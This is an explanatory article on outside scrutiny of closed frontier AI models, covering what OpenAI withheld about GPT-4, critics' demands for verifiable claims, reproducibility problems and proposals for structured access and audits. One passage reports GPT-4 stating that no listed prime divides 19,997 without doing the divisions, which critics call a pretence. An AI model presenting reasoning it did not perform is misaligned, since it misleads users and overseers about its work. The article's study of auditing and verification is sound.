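# Outside scrutiny of closed frontier AI models: the proposals of 2023 and the demand for verifiability

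## What did OpenAI withhold about GPT-4, and what did it offer instead?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and writes text. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it to paying subscribers and business customers on 14 March 2023. It was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published the same day, covers test scores and known risks in 98 pages but contains very little about how the company built the model. Critics objected at once that outsiders could not check the report's claims. By November, governments, companies and researchers had proposed several ways to let outsiders examine such models without publishing them.

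### Closed models and ways of examining them

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. A model's size in "parameters" is roughly the number of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, inspect its internal computations and alter it. GPT-4 is a closed model, which means that OpenAI keeps the weights to itself and outsiders can use the model only as a service.

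Programmers use a closed model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. OpenAI (2020) described its first API, opened that June for the GPT-3 models, as a "text in, text out" interface, and gave three reasons for offering it instead of releasing the models. Selling access helped pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and the company could cut off customers who misused the service but could not recall weights it had published. This arrangement limits outside researchers, because the developer decides who gets access and can change the model behind the interface. Access that only allows researchers to send inputs and see outputs is called black-box access.

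Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes it as updating the weights on examples of a particular task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Developers also use it for safety. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, but acknowledged that this changes a model's behaviour while its underlying capabilities stay latent. A tester who can fine-tune the model may therefore bring out abilities that a tester who can only type questions will miss.

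Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI borrowed a definition of it as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". External red-teaming is done by people from outside the company. In an audit, which is more demanding, an independent party examines whether a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. A red team can find many jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) without establishing whether the developer's published figures are right.

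### What the GPT-4 report contained

The report includes many test results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported weak results. GPT-4 got 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, and its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile.

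Scores like these mean less if the questions were in the model's training data. OpenAI wrote that a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, and that for each exam it also ran a version without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. It dropped one benchmark, BIG-bench, from its results after finding parts of it in the training data. Outsiders could not repeat these checks without that data, though the checks appear careful.

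OpenAI also withheld details in the section on scaling, where it wanted to show that it could use small models to predict how well a large one would perform. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training and L is the model's final error at predicting the next word, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. However, the accompanying chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI gave no values for a, b and c, so readers can see that the prediction was accurate but cannot tell how much compute was used to train GPT-4.

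The second half of the document is a system card, which describes a model's risks and what its developer did about them. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4 with the version it launched, and reported that its safety work had made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. It also conceded that jailbreaks still worked and that it had "cherry picked" the card's example conversations to illustrate particular harms. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model before release.

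### What it left out

A single sentence early in the report covers the omissions. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI declined to give further details on:

- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computing power used in training
- how it had put together the training data
- the training method

OpenAI's list of withheld details ends with "or similar". The details it did share were generic. GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained to predict text from public and licensed data and then fine-tuned on human feedback. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*, a Fortune article based on interviews with the researchers, Kahn (2023) reported that the company also would not discuss the model's carbon footprint or the number of chips needed to run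 it.

OpenAI withheld both the weights and the technical description of GPT-4, whereas it had described earlier models even when it withheld their weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold GPT-2's full weights for fear of misuse, but it gave the model's size (1.5 billion parameters) and the source of its training text. OpenAI released the weights nine months later. It offered GPT-3 only through an API, but Brown and colleagues published the model's 175 billion parameter count, its 96 layers, each dataset's share of the training mix and the compute used.

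### The offer of scrutiny without release

OpenAI followed its list of omissions with a two-sentence offer, the first of 2023's proposals for scrutiny in place of publication. It wrote, "We are committed to independent auditing of our technologies," and said it planned to show further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of being more open.

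OpenAI also did not name the third parties, set a date, or say whether they could publish what they learned. They would advise, but OpenAI would still decide what to disclose. For auditing, OpenAI referred readers to the system card for "some initial steps and ideas", but the card's main text has no passage on independent auditing, though it discusses red-teaming, a different practice, at length.

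More concretely, OpenAI published the code of OpenAI Evals, its framework for building and running benchmarks, so that other people could write tests and run them on models like GPT-4. The system card also mentions a researcher access programme. Both let outsiders measure what the model does, but they don't fill the gaps listed above because they don't show how OpenAI made it.

### OpenAI's reasons

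The report gives both competition and safety as reasons for the secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition first in interviews that week in March 2023. He told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason for limiting information as models grew more capable. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview for The Verge the day after the release, he told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

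OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others. Asked why it had changed course, Sutskever told Vincent, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He told MIT Technology Review that safety "is not a binary thing; it is a process", a remark that VICE's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reprinted.

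The system card could support another safety argument for the omissions, though OpenAI did not make that connection. The company worried about "acceleration", a race between developers in which safety standards slip. It had asked expert forecasters how the way it launched GPT-4 might affect such a race, and they predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would each slow it. Keeping rivals from learning how GPT-4 was built would fit that reasoning, but it would fit the commercial motive equally well, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

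Some observers suspected a third motive, fear of copyright suits over the training text. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the company could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged to The Verge that if more people studied the models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good", and said that OpenAI already gave certain academic and research institutions access for this purpose. OpenAI's two stated reasons for withholding details, competition and safety, are reasons against telling everyone. They leave room for checks by an outside auditor bound to confidentiality, provided somebody could settle who would do the checking and what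 they would see. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI had good reasons for its reticence, but that individual companies should not be the ones making such decisions and independent third parties should play a larger part.

### From March to November 2023

Over the next eight months the idea moved from two sentences in a company's report to public promises:

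- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 and commits itself to independent auditing.
- **12 June:** The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research.
- **21 July:** Seven companies, OpenAI among them, make voluntary commitments at the White House, including external red-teaming of their models.
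- **October:** Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager publish a report on structured access for researchers, that is, controlled use or study of a model that stays in the developer's hands.
- **1–2 November:** The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discuss the testing of frontier models.

### What developers disclose now

None of these steps obliged a company to publish what OpenAI had left out, and OpenAI did not volunteer it. In May 2024, fourteen months after the release, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) scored GPT-4 item by item. CRFM is the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. GPT-4 got zero for disclosure of data size, data sources, training compute, the amount and type of hardware, energy use and carbon emissions. The assessors cited the same sentence of the 2023 report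 to justify nearly all of these scores. OpenAI got credit for smaller disclosures, such as describing the stages of training and a filter that removed erotic text from the data.

That assessment comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored major developers on 100 indicators since October 2023. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition to 58 in the second, then fell to 40 in the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's score fell 14 points between the second and third editions. AIgazine, a trade publication, reports 2025 scores of 35 for OpenAI, 41 for Google and 46 for Anthropic.

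These averages are not strictly comparable. For the second edition, companies could file their own reports, and much of the rise came from facts they made public in doing so. For the third, the researchers rewrote the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes, raised the bar for several of them. The set of companies also changed. So some of the fall from 58 to 40 probably reflects these changes rather than less disclosure. Two other findings are harder to explain this way. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had once disclosed; AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. And among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025. A stricter test alone would not reorder the companies, although a different mix of questions might.

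For outside checking, the details about evaluations matter more than the total scores. Developers now publish many test results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Only some developers let third parties evaluate a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which OpenAI had asked readers to take on trust in 2023. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee this kind of disclosure. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. IBM itself scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to enterprises and its model does not rival the strongest ones.

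Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public record of the whole GPT series in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* and found that OpenAI shared less research detail about its models as they spread into more uses. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each have a substantial report, whereas information about later models is scattered across system cards, model pages and release notes. The review credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by putting benchmark results, safety disclosures and limitations in one place. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each request to a faster model or to one that reasons for longer, and Afridi and colleagues observe that "the model" and the deployed product have become hard to separate. Someone who tests GPT-5 through the ordinary service may not know which model produced the answer.

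## What did critics mean when they said claims about GPT-4 could not be verified?

Critics of GPT-4's release agreed that they could not verify OpenAI's claims about it, but they did not all want the same thing. An engineer who wanted to rerun OpenAI's tests needed the test code and a version of the model that would not change. A linguist who wanted to know what biases the model had picked up needed a description of its training text, which an arrangement that satisfied the engineer might not provide.

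### Gary Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made the most detailed version of this complaint in late March 2023. He was responding to researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, who had used GPT-4 before its release and described it as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. That term usually means software that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

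Marcus argued that nobody outside the two companies could seriously test this claim, because outsiders did not have the training data. His argument implicitly assumes that general intelligence means handling unfamiliar problems. If a model saw a puzzle and its solution during training, it may reproduce the solution, and that answer looks the same as one it reasoned out. A tester has to know whether the puzzle was in the data to tell memory from reasoning.

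OpenAI's own exam results were hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, but 39% of the questions were in its training data. Without those questions, its score was 167. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out that nobody can say whether 167 is good, because no human has taken only 61% of an LSAT and the removed questions may have been the hardest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised the same worry about testing on training data in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They added that exams designed for humans mean little for chatbots, an objection that full disclosure by OpenAI would not have answered.

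Marcus also pointed out, crediting Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. A new puzzle that a researcher typed into the service might therefore be used to train the next version of the model. Marcus thought this destroyed the scientific community's ability to test how well the models generalise, but the damage seems narrower. Researchers can still write new puzzles and test a model on each one once. They can no longer use the same puzzle to compare later versions, which is the obvious way to find out whether the models are improving.

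Marcus then turned to public safety. Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, he wrote, because the public has no great interest in knowing it, but if the formula might end democracy or give people fatal medical advice, there would be public hearings. He argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had themselves listed serious risks, and that by shutting scientists out they had left only themselves able to address those risks. He concluded that the public should demand transparency and, failing that, consider shutting the projects down.

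His premises don't support a claim this strong. Outsiders can use the ordinary service to find harmful outputs and then publicise them, and a regulator can act on a harm without knowing how many parameters a model has. His claim about remedies is better supported, since only someone who holds the model can retrain it.

### What the other critics asked for

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a widely used programming library, wanted readers to be able to validate GPT-4's numbers, as they normally can with an academic benchmark paper. He told VentureBeat the day after the release that when he publishes a comparison, he measures his system against public ones, posts the code and specifies the data. He objected to OpenAI presenting its claims as research. He did not mind a company keeping secrets and boasting that its product is ten times faster, because readers know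 to discount the boast. He also asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong, and compared OpenAI to a bank not subject to oversight by FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers.

Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, told VICE that she found it hard to rely on results she "can't verify or replicate". She also wanted figures for the hours that human evaluators and annotators had worked and for the emissions from training. *GPT-4 is here* (2023), a news story in Nature, reported that many scientists shared her frustration with the secrecy. In that story, Luccioni argued that closed models are a dead end for science because other researchers cannot build on them.

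In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), Ben Schmidt, a former history professor who had become a vice president at the dataset-analysis company Nomic, asked about the training data. He argued that training text shapes what a model writes, so people need to know what biases the text contains to decide where not to use the model. He also had reason to distrust OpenAI's choices, because the company had selected web pages for GPT-2 by their Reddit upvotes and then used that collection as a standard of quality when filtering text for GPT-3.

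Schmidt told Gizmodo that even the GPT-3 paper had gaps. It lists two collections called Books1 and Books2, which made up 16% of the training data, but does not identify the books in them. He did not insist on seeing the data itself, and pointed to Google's paper on Gopher and Meta's on LLaMA as more transparent because they described the size, origin and processing of the training data, although neither company released the full dataset.

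Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, also asked for documentation of both the dataset's contents and the trained model's properties. Without it, she wrote in a post that Gizmodo reprinted, people cannot understand a model's biases, work on reducing them, or judge whether the model suits a given use.

### Four tests

The critics never drew up a joint list, and the sorting of their demands into four tests is this reference's own.

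| Test | Can an outsider... | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | run the same test on the same model and get the same result? | Falcon, Luccioni |
| Interpret | tell what a result means, for example whether a score reflects ability or memory? | Marcus, Schmidt, Bender |
| Check | set the developer's claim against evidence that the developer did not select? | Falcon, Luccioni, Marcus |
| Report | publish the findings, including unwelcome ones? | Gizmodo, and Marcus by implication |

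Critics stated the demand to report less directly than their other demands. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI said it had shared some data with outside auditors, but doubted that the public would ever see the auditors' full findings on GPT-4. An auditor bound by confidentiality might check a claim thoroughly and still be unable to tell the public that it was false. The public would then have to trust the auditor, or the developer's account of what the auditor found.

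### Repeating a result

OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in 2023 showed one obstacle to repeating a result on a closed model. On Monday 20 March, six days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing program code, that Thursday. Researchers had used Codex heavily. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Narayanan and Kapoor found 96 computer science papers with the word "Codex" in their abstracts. The count is rough because it leaves out papers that appeared outside the collection they searched, as they noted, and some of the 96 may not have depended on the model. Anyone who reran such an experiment on a different model and got a different answer would not know whether the original paper was wrong or the new model behaved differently.

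The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick as replying that Codex had been free and in a limited beta from the start. That answer is reasonable for a business customer but does not help a scientist whose published result depends on the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced that researchers could keep using Codex, writing, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model". They had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access was for a limited, unstated period. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for one Codex model, so the extended access seems to have lasted about nine months.

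A model can also change while keeping its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known test, they asked each one to think step by step and say whether a given number was prime. The revised paper uses 500 prime and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers.

| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
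|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% correct | 76.2% correct |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

The first edition of the study used only the 500 primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, which was later renamed AI as Normal Technology. In their own test with 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. On a test containing only primes, this switch looks like a collapse in ability. In their view, neither version could do the task, and OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed which way the model guessed.

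The revised figures for the June version support them. Chen and colleagues report how often it answered "composite" for primes and for composites, which works out to 499 of the 500 composites right and only 12 of the 500 primes. It would have scored about 2% on a test of primes alone and almost 100% on a test of composites alone.

The two teams' results for the March version still differ, probably because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, so a model can tell they are composite from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removes that kind of shortcut.

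Both teams also looked at the same answer from the March version, about the number 19,997, but disagreed about what it meant. The model listed the primes it had to try and stated that none of them divides 19,997. Chen and colleagues presented this as correct reasoning, and added that on a second attempt the model went through the divisors one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor called it a pretence because the model had not done the divisions.

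Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that the study showed a change in the model's behaviour but no loss of capability. Another task in the study supports this. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1). When they told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. When they left the instruction out, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate.

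This doesn't help someone trying to repeat a published result, because the old prompt no longer works whichever explanation is right. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* noted that outsiders could only speculate about why the model had changed, although OpenAI acknowledged on 20 July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor found the disputed experiment on prime numbers easy to rerun, because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers, and OpenAI was still serving both versions. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in March that OpenAI kept such fixed versions for only three months, but it kept these for much longer. OpenAI closed the March version of GPT-4 to new users in January 2024 and shut it down on 26 March 2026. It shut down the June version on 23 October 2026, so nobody can rerun the experiment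 through the standard API any more. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards through its sales team.

In response, the computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed in April 2023 that nobody should require a paper to compare its results with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Simon Willison drew attention to her proposal in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for computational linguistics, has since advised reviewers not to ask for such comparisons. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other research venue with a policy on closed models, and they cite surveys showing that the use of such models is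 common and in many cases growing.

### Verifiable claims before GPT-4

The demand for verifiability was older than GPT-4, and OpenAI staff had helped formulate it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out how AI developers could make claims that other people can assess. The report has 59 authors, and two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. The evidence only has to be enough to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

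By this definition, the claim that GPT-4 was an early general intelligence is too vague to verify, even with access to the data. Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early version, and examining the training set would not settle that. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content is precise enough to check, but an outsider would need the requests, the rule for grading the answers, and the same two models.

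Brundage and colleagues also borrow a scheme from nuclear and aviation safety that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument linking the two. If a reader concludes from GPT-4's bar exam score that the model reasons like a good law graduate, the conclusion is the claim and the score is the evidence. The reader has supplied the argument that the score means the same for a model as for a person. Repeating the exam could confirm the score but would not test that argument.

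"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations, including third-party auditing, red-teaming, and audit trails, which are records of how a developer built and used a system. It also recommends that one or more AI labs measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, a figure OpenAI later withheld for GPT-4. Another recommendation is that governments fund computing power for academics, because a university that cannot afford to train a large model cannot reproduce one, even from a full description.

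Brundage and colleagues differ from the critics of 2023 on secrecy. Schmidt and Bender wanted documentation that anyone could read. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and personal information, and propose that independent auditors see the private material and judge whether the developer's claims are accurate. This arrangement could pass the check test even if nothing were released to the public. Whether it passed the report test would depend on its terms, because they say only that auditors "might" make their results public. They concede that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, that somebody would have to bear the cost, and that "not all important claims admit verification".

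### What outsiders can check from outputs alone

Some claims about GPT-4 can be checked from a single output, so Marcus overstated the problem when he wrote that with GPT-4 "everything must be taken on faith". If a user gets the model to give instructions that it should refuse, the user has shown that its safeguards can fail, whatever its training data contained. A mathematician can also check a proof the model writes without knowing anything about the model.

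Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models for what they call existence proofs, which show that a system can do something at least once, and for solutions that people can verify independently. Claims about how a model generally behaves are harder to verify, because the tester needs a version that stays fixed. The developer may also have added hidden instructions and filters, in which case the tester is measuring the whole product rather than the model alone.

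Researchers can also find some of a closed model's biases from its outputs, by sending it pairs of questions that differ only in a person's name or sex and comparing the answers. This finds only the biases they thought to look for. A description of the training data would suggest where else to look. Schmidt thought OpenAI's secrecy made it impossible to know what biases GPT-4 had, and such a description is closer to what he was asking for.

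Researchers can partly test even generalisation, Marcus's central example, by using problems that did not exist when the model was trained. The Microsoft team he criticised did this with 100 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. All of them dated from after 8 October 2022, when GPT-4's initial training was over. Outsiders can also compare a model's results on older and newer problems. On Codeforces and Project Euler, two sites of programming and mathematical puzzles, GPT models' success varied with a problem's age and with how often it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers.

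Testing generalisation does not strictly require access to the training data, but access would make the test much better. This is because a problem posted in November 2022 may be a rewording of an older one, and outsiders usually have only the developer's word for when the training data ends.

### Would publishing the weights have been enough?

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights in March 2023 but disclosed nothing about the training data, tests would have been far easier to repeat. Anyone with enough hardware could have kept a copy and could rerun the prime number experiment today, although differences in hardware and software can change a model's answers somewhat. Researchers would also have been freer to report what they found, because they would not have depended on OpenAI for continued access.

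Open weights would have only partly improved interpretation. Researchers could have studied the model's internal computations, but the weights would not have come with a list of the texts used to train it. Michaelov and colleagues call training data perhaps the most prominent thing missing from open-weights releases. Marcus would still not have known which puzzles GPT-4 had seen before, and Schmidt would still have had to guess about the books in its training data.

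Outsiders would have needed different information to check different claims about GPT-4. With the model's weights and the code to run them, anyone could have counted its parameters and seen its architecture, two of the facts that OpenAI withheld. But nobody could have determined the emissions from training or the hours that annotators worked from the weights, and these were the figures Luccioni wanted. To check what OpenAI's safety work had achieved, an outsider would also have needed the weights from before that work.

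Some developers document a model without releasing its weights. Google's Gopher paper described the training data in some detail, but Google did not release the model, so readers could not run it. A few developers publish nearly everything. Michaelov and colleagues name the Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM models, which come with their weights, training data, training code and saved copies from different stages of training. A researcher who doubts a score on one of these models can search the training text for the test questions. None of them is a frontier model, and the researcher still has to choose sensible questions, because a test of five hundred primes would be as misleading for OLMo as it was for GPT-4.

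## How was structured access supposed to work?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers had proposed ways for outsiders to study models that developers would not publish. The fullest proposal was Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a handbook chapter he wrote at the University of Oxford. Under structured access, people can use or study a model only through interactions that the developer controls by technical means and often paperwork. Shevlane designed it mainly to prevent misuse. He thought the same controls could also make outside research safe, but worked out that part in much less detail.

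### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and when run on a suitable computer, it can write essays or sort social media posts. A developer that publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool. If the developer instead keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests, people can use the model without getting the file. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

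Earlier debates about publishing AI research were mostly about which information to withhold. Shevlane thinks this works for plain facts, since a government can disclose some facts about its weapons and keep others private. It works badly for technical know-how, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes and no partial set enables only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. A developer also can't take published information back or stop its recipients from sharing it.

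The GPT-3 API was an early example of structured access. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 did not meet this definition, because anyone who downloaded a version could keep and alter it.

### Controls on use and on copying

Shevlane's use controls determine who may do what with a model. Developers can build them into the software or into the procedures around it. A company that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way. OpenAI relied heavily on procedures for GPT-3. It treated uses such as keyword extraction as generally safe, banned uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor what customers sent to the model and cut off their access.

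Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from bypassing the use controls. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it to avoid, and someone with the training code and data can build a new version without the restrictions. The developer therefore has to keep the weights, code and data private and guard against their theft from its servers. It also has to stop customers from training a copy on the model's answers, for example by limiting the number of queries.

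A developer can try to build such controls into a model that runs on the customer's own machine. Shevlane lists several methods, including extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, and encryption that makes the model work well only with a secret key. He still considers this difficult, because the developer can't see what the customer is doing. He would accept running the model locally where the cloud is unavailable, as in a self-driving car that may lose its connection. Otherwise he prefers cloud services, where the developer can monitor use, change the rules as it learns more, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

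For researchers, the developer's power to withdraw things is also a serious drawback, as the people whose experiments depended on Codex found out.

### How outsiders would study a borrowed model

Shevlane did not want structured access to become an excuse for secrecy. He wrote that developers usually wouldn't need to keep everything secret, because some facts are very valuable to the public but of little use to someone copying a model. The number of hours annotators worked on GPT-4, one of the figures Sasha Luccioni asked for, seems to be such a fact. Training emissions are a harder case, because disclosing them would give rivals a rough idea of how much computing power OpenAI had used.

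For research that goes deeper than asking questions, Shevlane suggests that an outsider could write a program to analyse the model's internal workings and upload it to the developer, which would run it and send back the results. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his short summary of the chapter, compares this to privacy-preserving research on health records. This lets the outsider choose the test without receiving the weights. But the outsider has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and returned all of the output, unless cryptography or special hardware can prove it. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) also notes that when a developer runs evaluations for a researcher, its staff become a bottleneck, and research that requires interaction with the model becomes impossible.

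Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers deeper access through its cloud interface if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. They could then follow up a surprising result straight away. Shevlane leaves open whether they could study single neurons or only the broader activity of the model's layers. He also doesn't say who would decide which findings are too useful to someone copying the model. If the developer decides, it can hold back an embarrassing result by claiming that it reveals too much about the design, and the arrangement fails the report test.

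His third idea is a shared hub, a "GitHub for structured access", where many developers would place their models and expert staff would decide who could use which abilities. He meant it mainly for academic labs and small companies that can't afford to run their own service. A hub could help verification a lot if frontier developers joined, because a host with no stake in a model's reputation could keep old versions running. But those developers need a hub least, and they would have to trust another organisation with their weights.

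In the shorter piece, Shevlane also proposes special logins for researchers and access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at earlier stages of training. With checkpoints of GPT-4, an outsider could have measured the effect of OpenAI's safety work by prompting the earlier and later versions on OpenAI's servers, without having a copy of either version's weights.

### A review board and a scale of openness

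Liang and colleagues, a group at Stanford, were less concerned with finding the right release policy than with who should choose it. They thought it a mistake for each developer to decide alone, partly because one careless release could harm everybody. They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society, which would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research questions it considers most critical.
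2. A researcher submits two or three pages setting out the aims, the kind of access and computing budget needed, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them the developer, review the proposal and can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it releases what the researcher asked for.

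The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues hoped that shared norms would grow out of many decisions about particular projects. Their plan covered training data and code as well as the model, which made it broader than Shevlane's in one respect that matters for the interpret test. However, it depended on developers choosing to take part, and its workflow had no rule about who controls the publication of results. The plan does not seem to have got far. In August 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study by Harrington and Vermeulen supported by the Mozilla Foundation, still described the board as a proposal.

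In February 2023, a month before GPT-4, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the options on a scale of six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or paper | Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of months | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
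| Cloud or API | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BLOOM |

On this scale GPT-4 was a hosted and API model. Solaiman claims that more open systems are generally easier to audit and harder to control. She also separates the model from the material people need to analyse its risks, such as training data and evaluation results, and from the material they need to replicate it, such as training code. Hosted and API access cover only the model. This is the main gap in structured access as developers practised it, because better access to the model would not have given Ben Schmidt and Emily Bender the description of the data they wanted.

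Solaiman's single scale from closed to open can hide this difference. It puts DeepMind's Gopher at the fully closed end, but a researcher worried about biases in the training data could learn more from the Gopher paper than from GPT-4's API. Liang and colleagues had already warned against treating release as a single scale, and asked separately what a developer releases, to whom, when and how.

### Does it give developers too much power?

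Shevlane raises the objection that letting developers decide who may use a model and for what gives them power over everyone else, which they may use to protect their sales. He replies that structured access can operate within a wider system of rules. Governments could set standards for who gets which abilities, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and could require developers to let outside researchers run tests on a model's internals. Independent civil society bodies could set such standards instead.

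He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. Someone who downloads the weights is free to use them but has no say over how other people use them. Wider availability may mostly help those who are already powerful. He observes that handcuffs are easy to buy, but this has not spread the power to make arrests, and that an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss.

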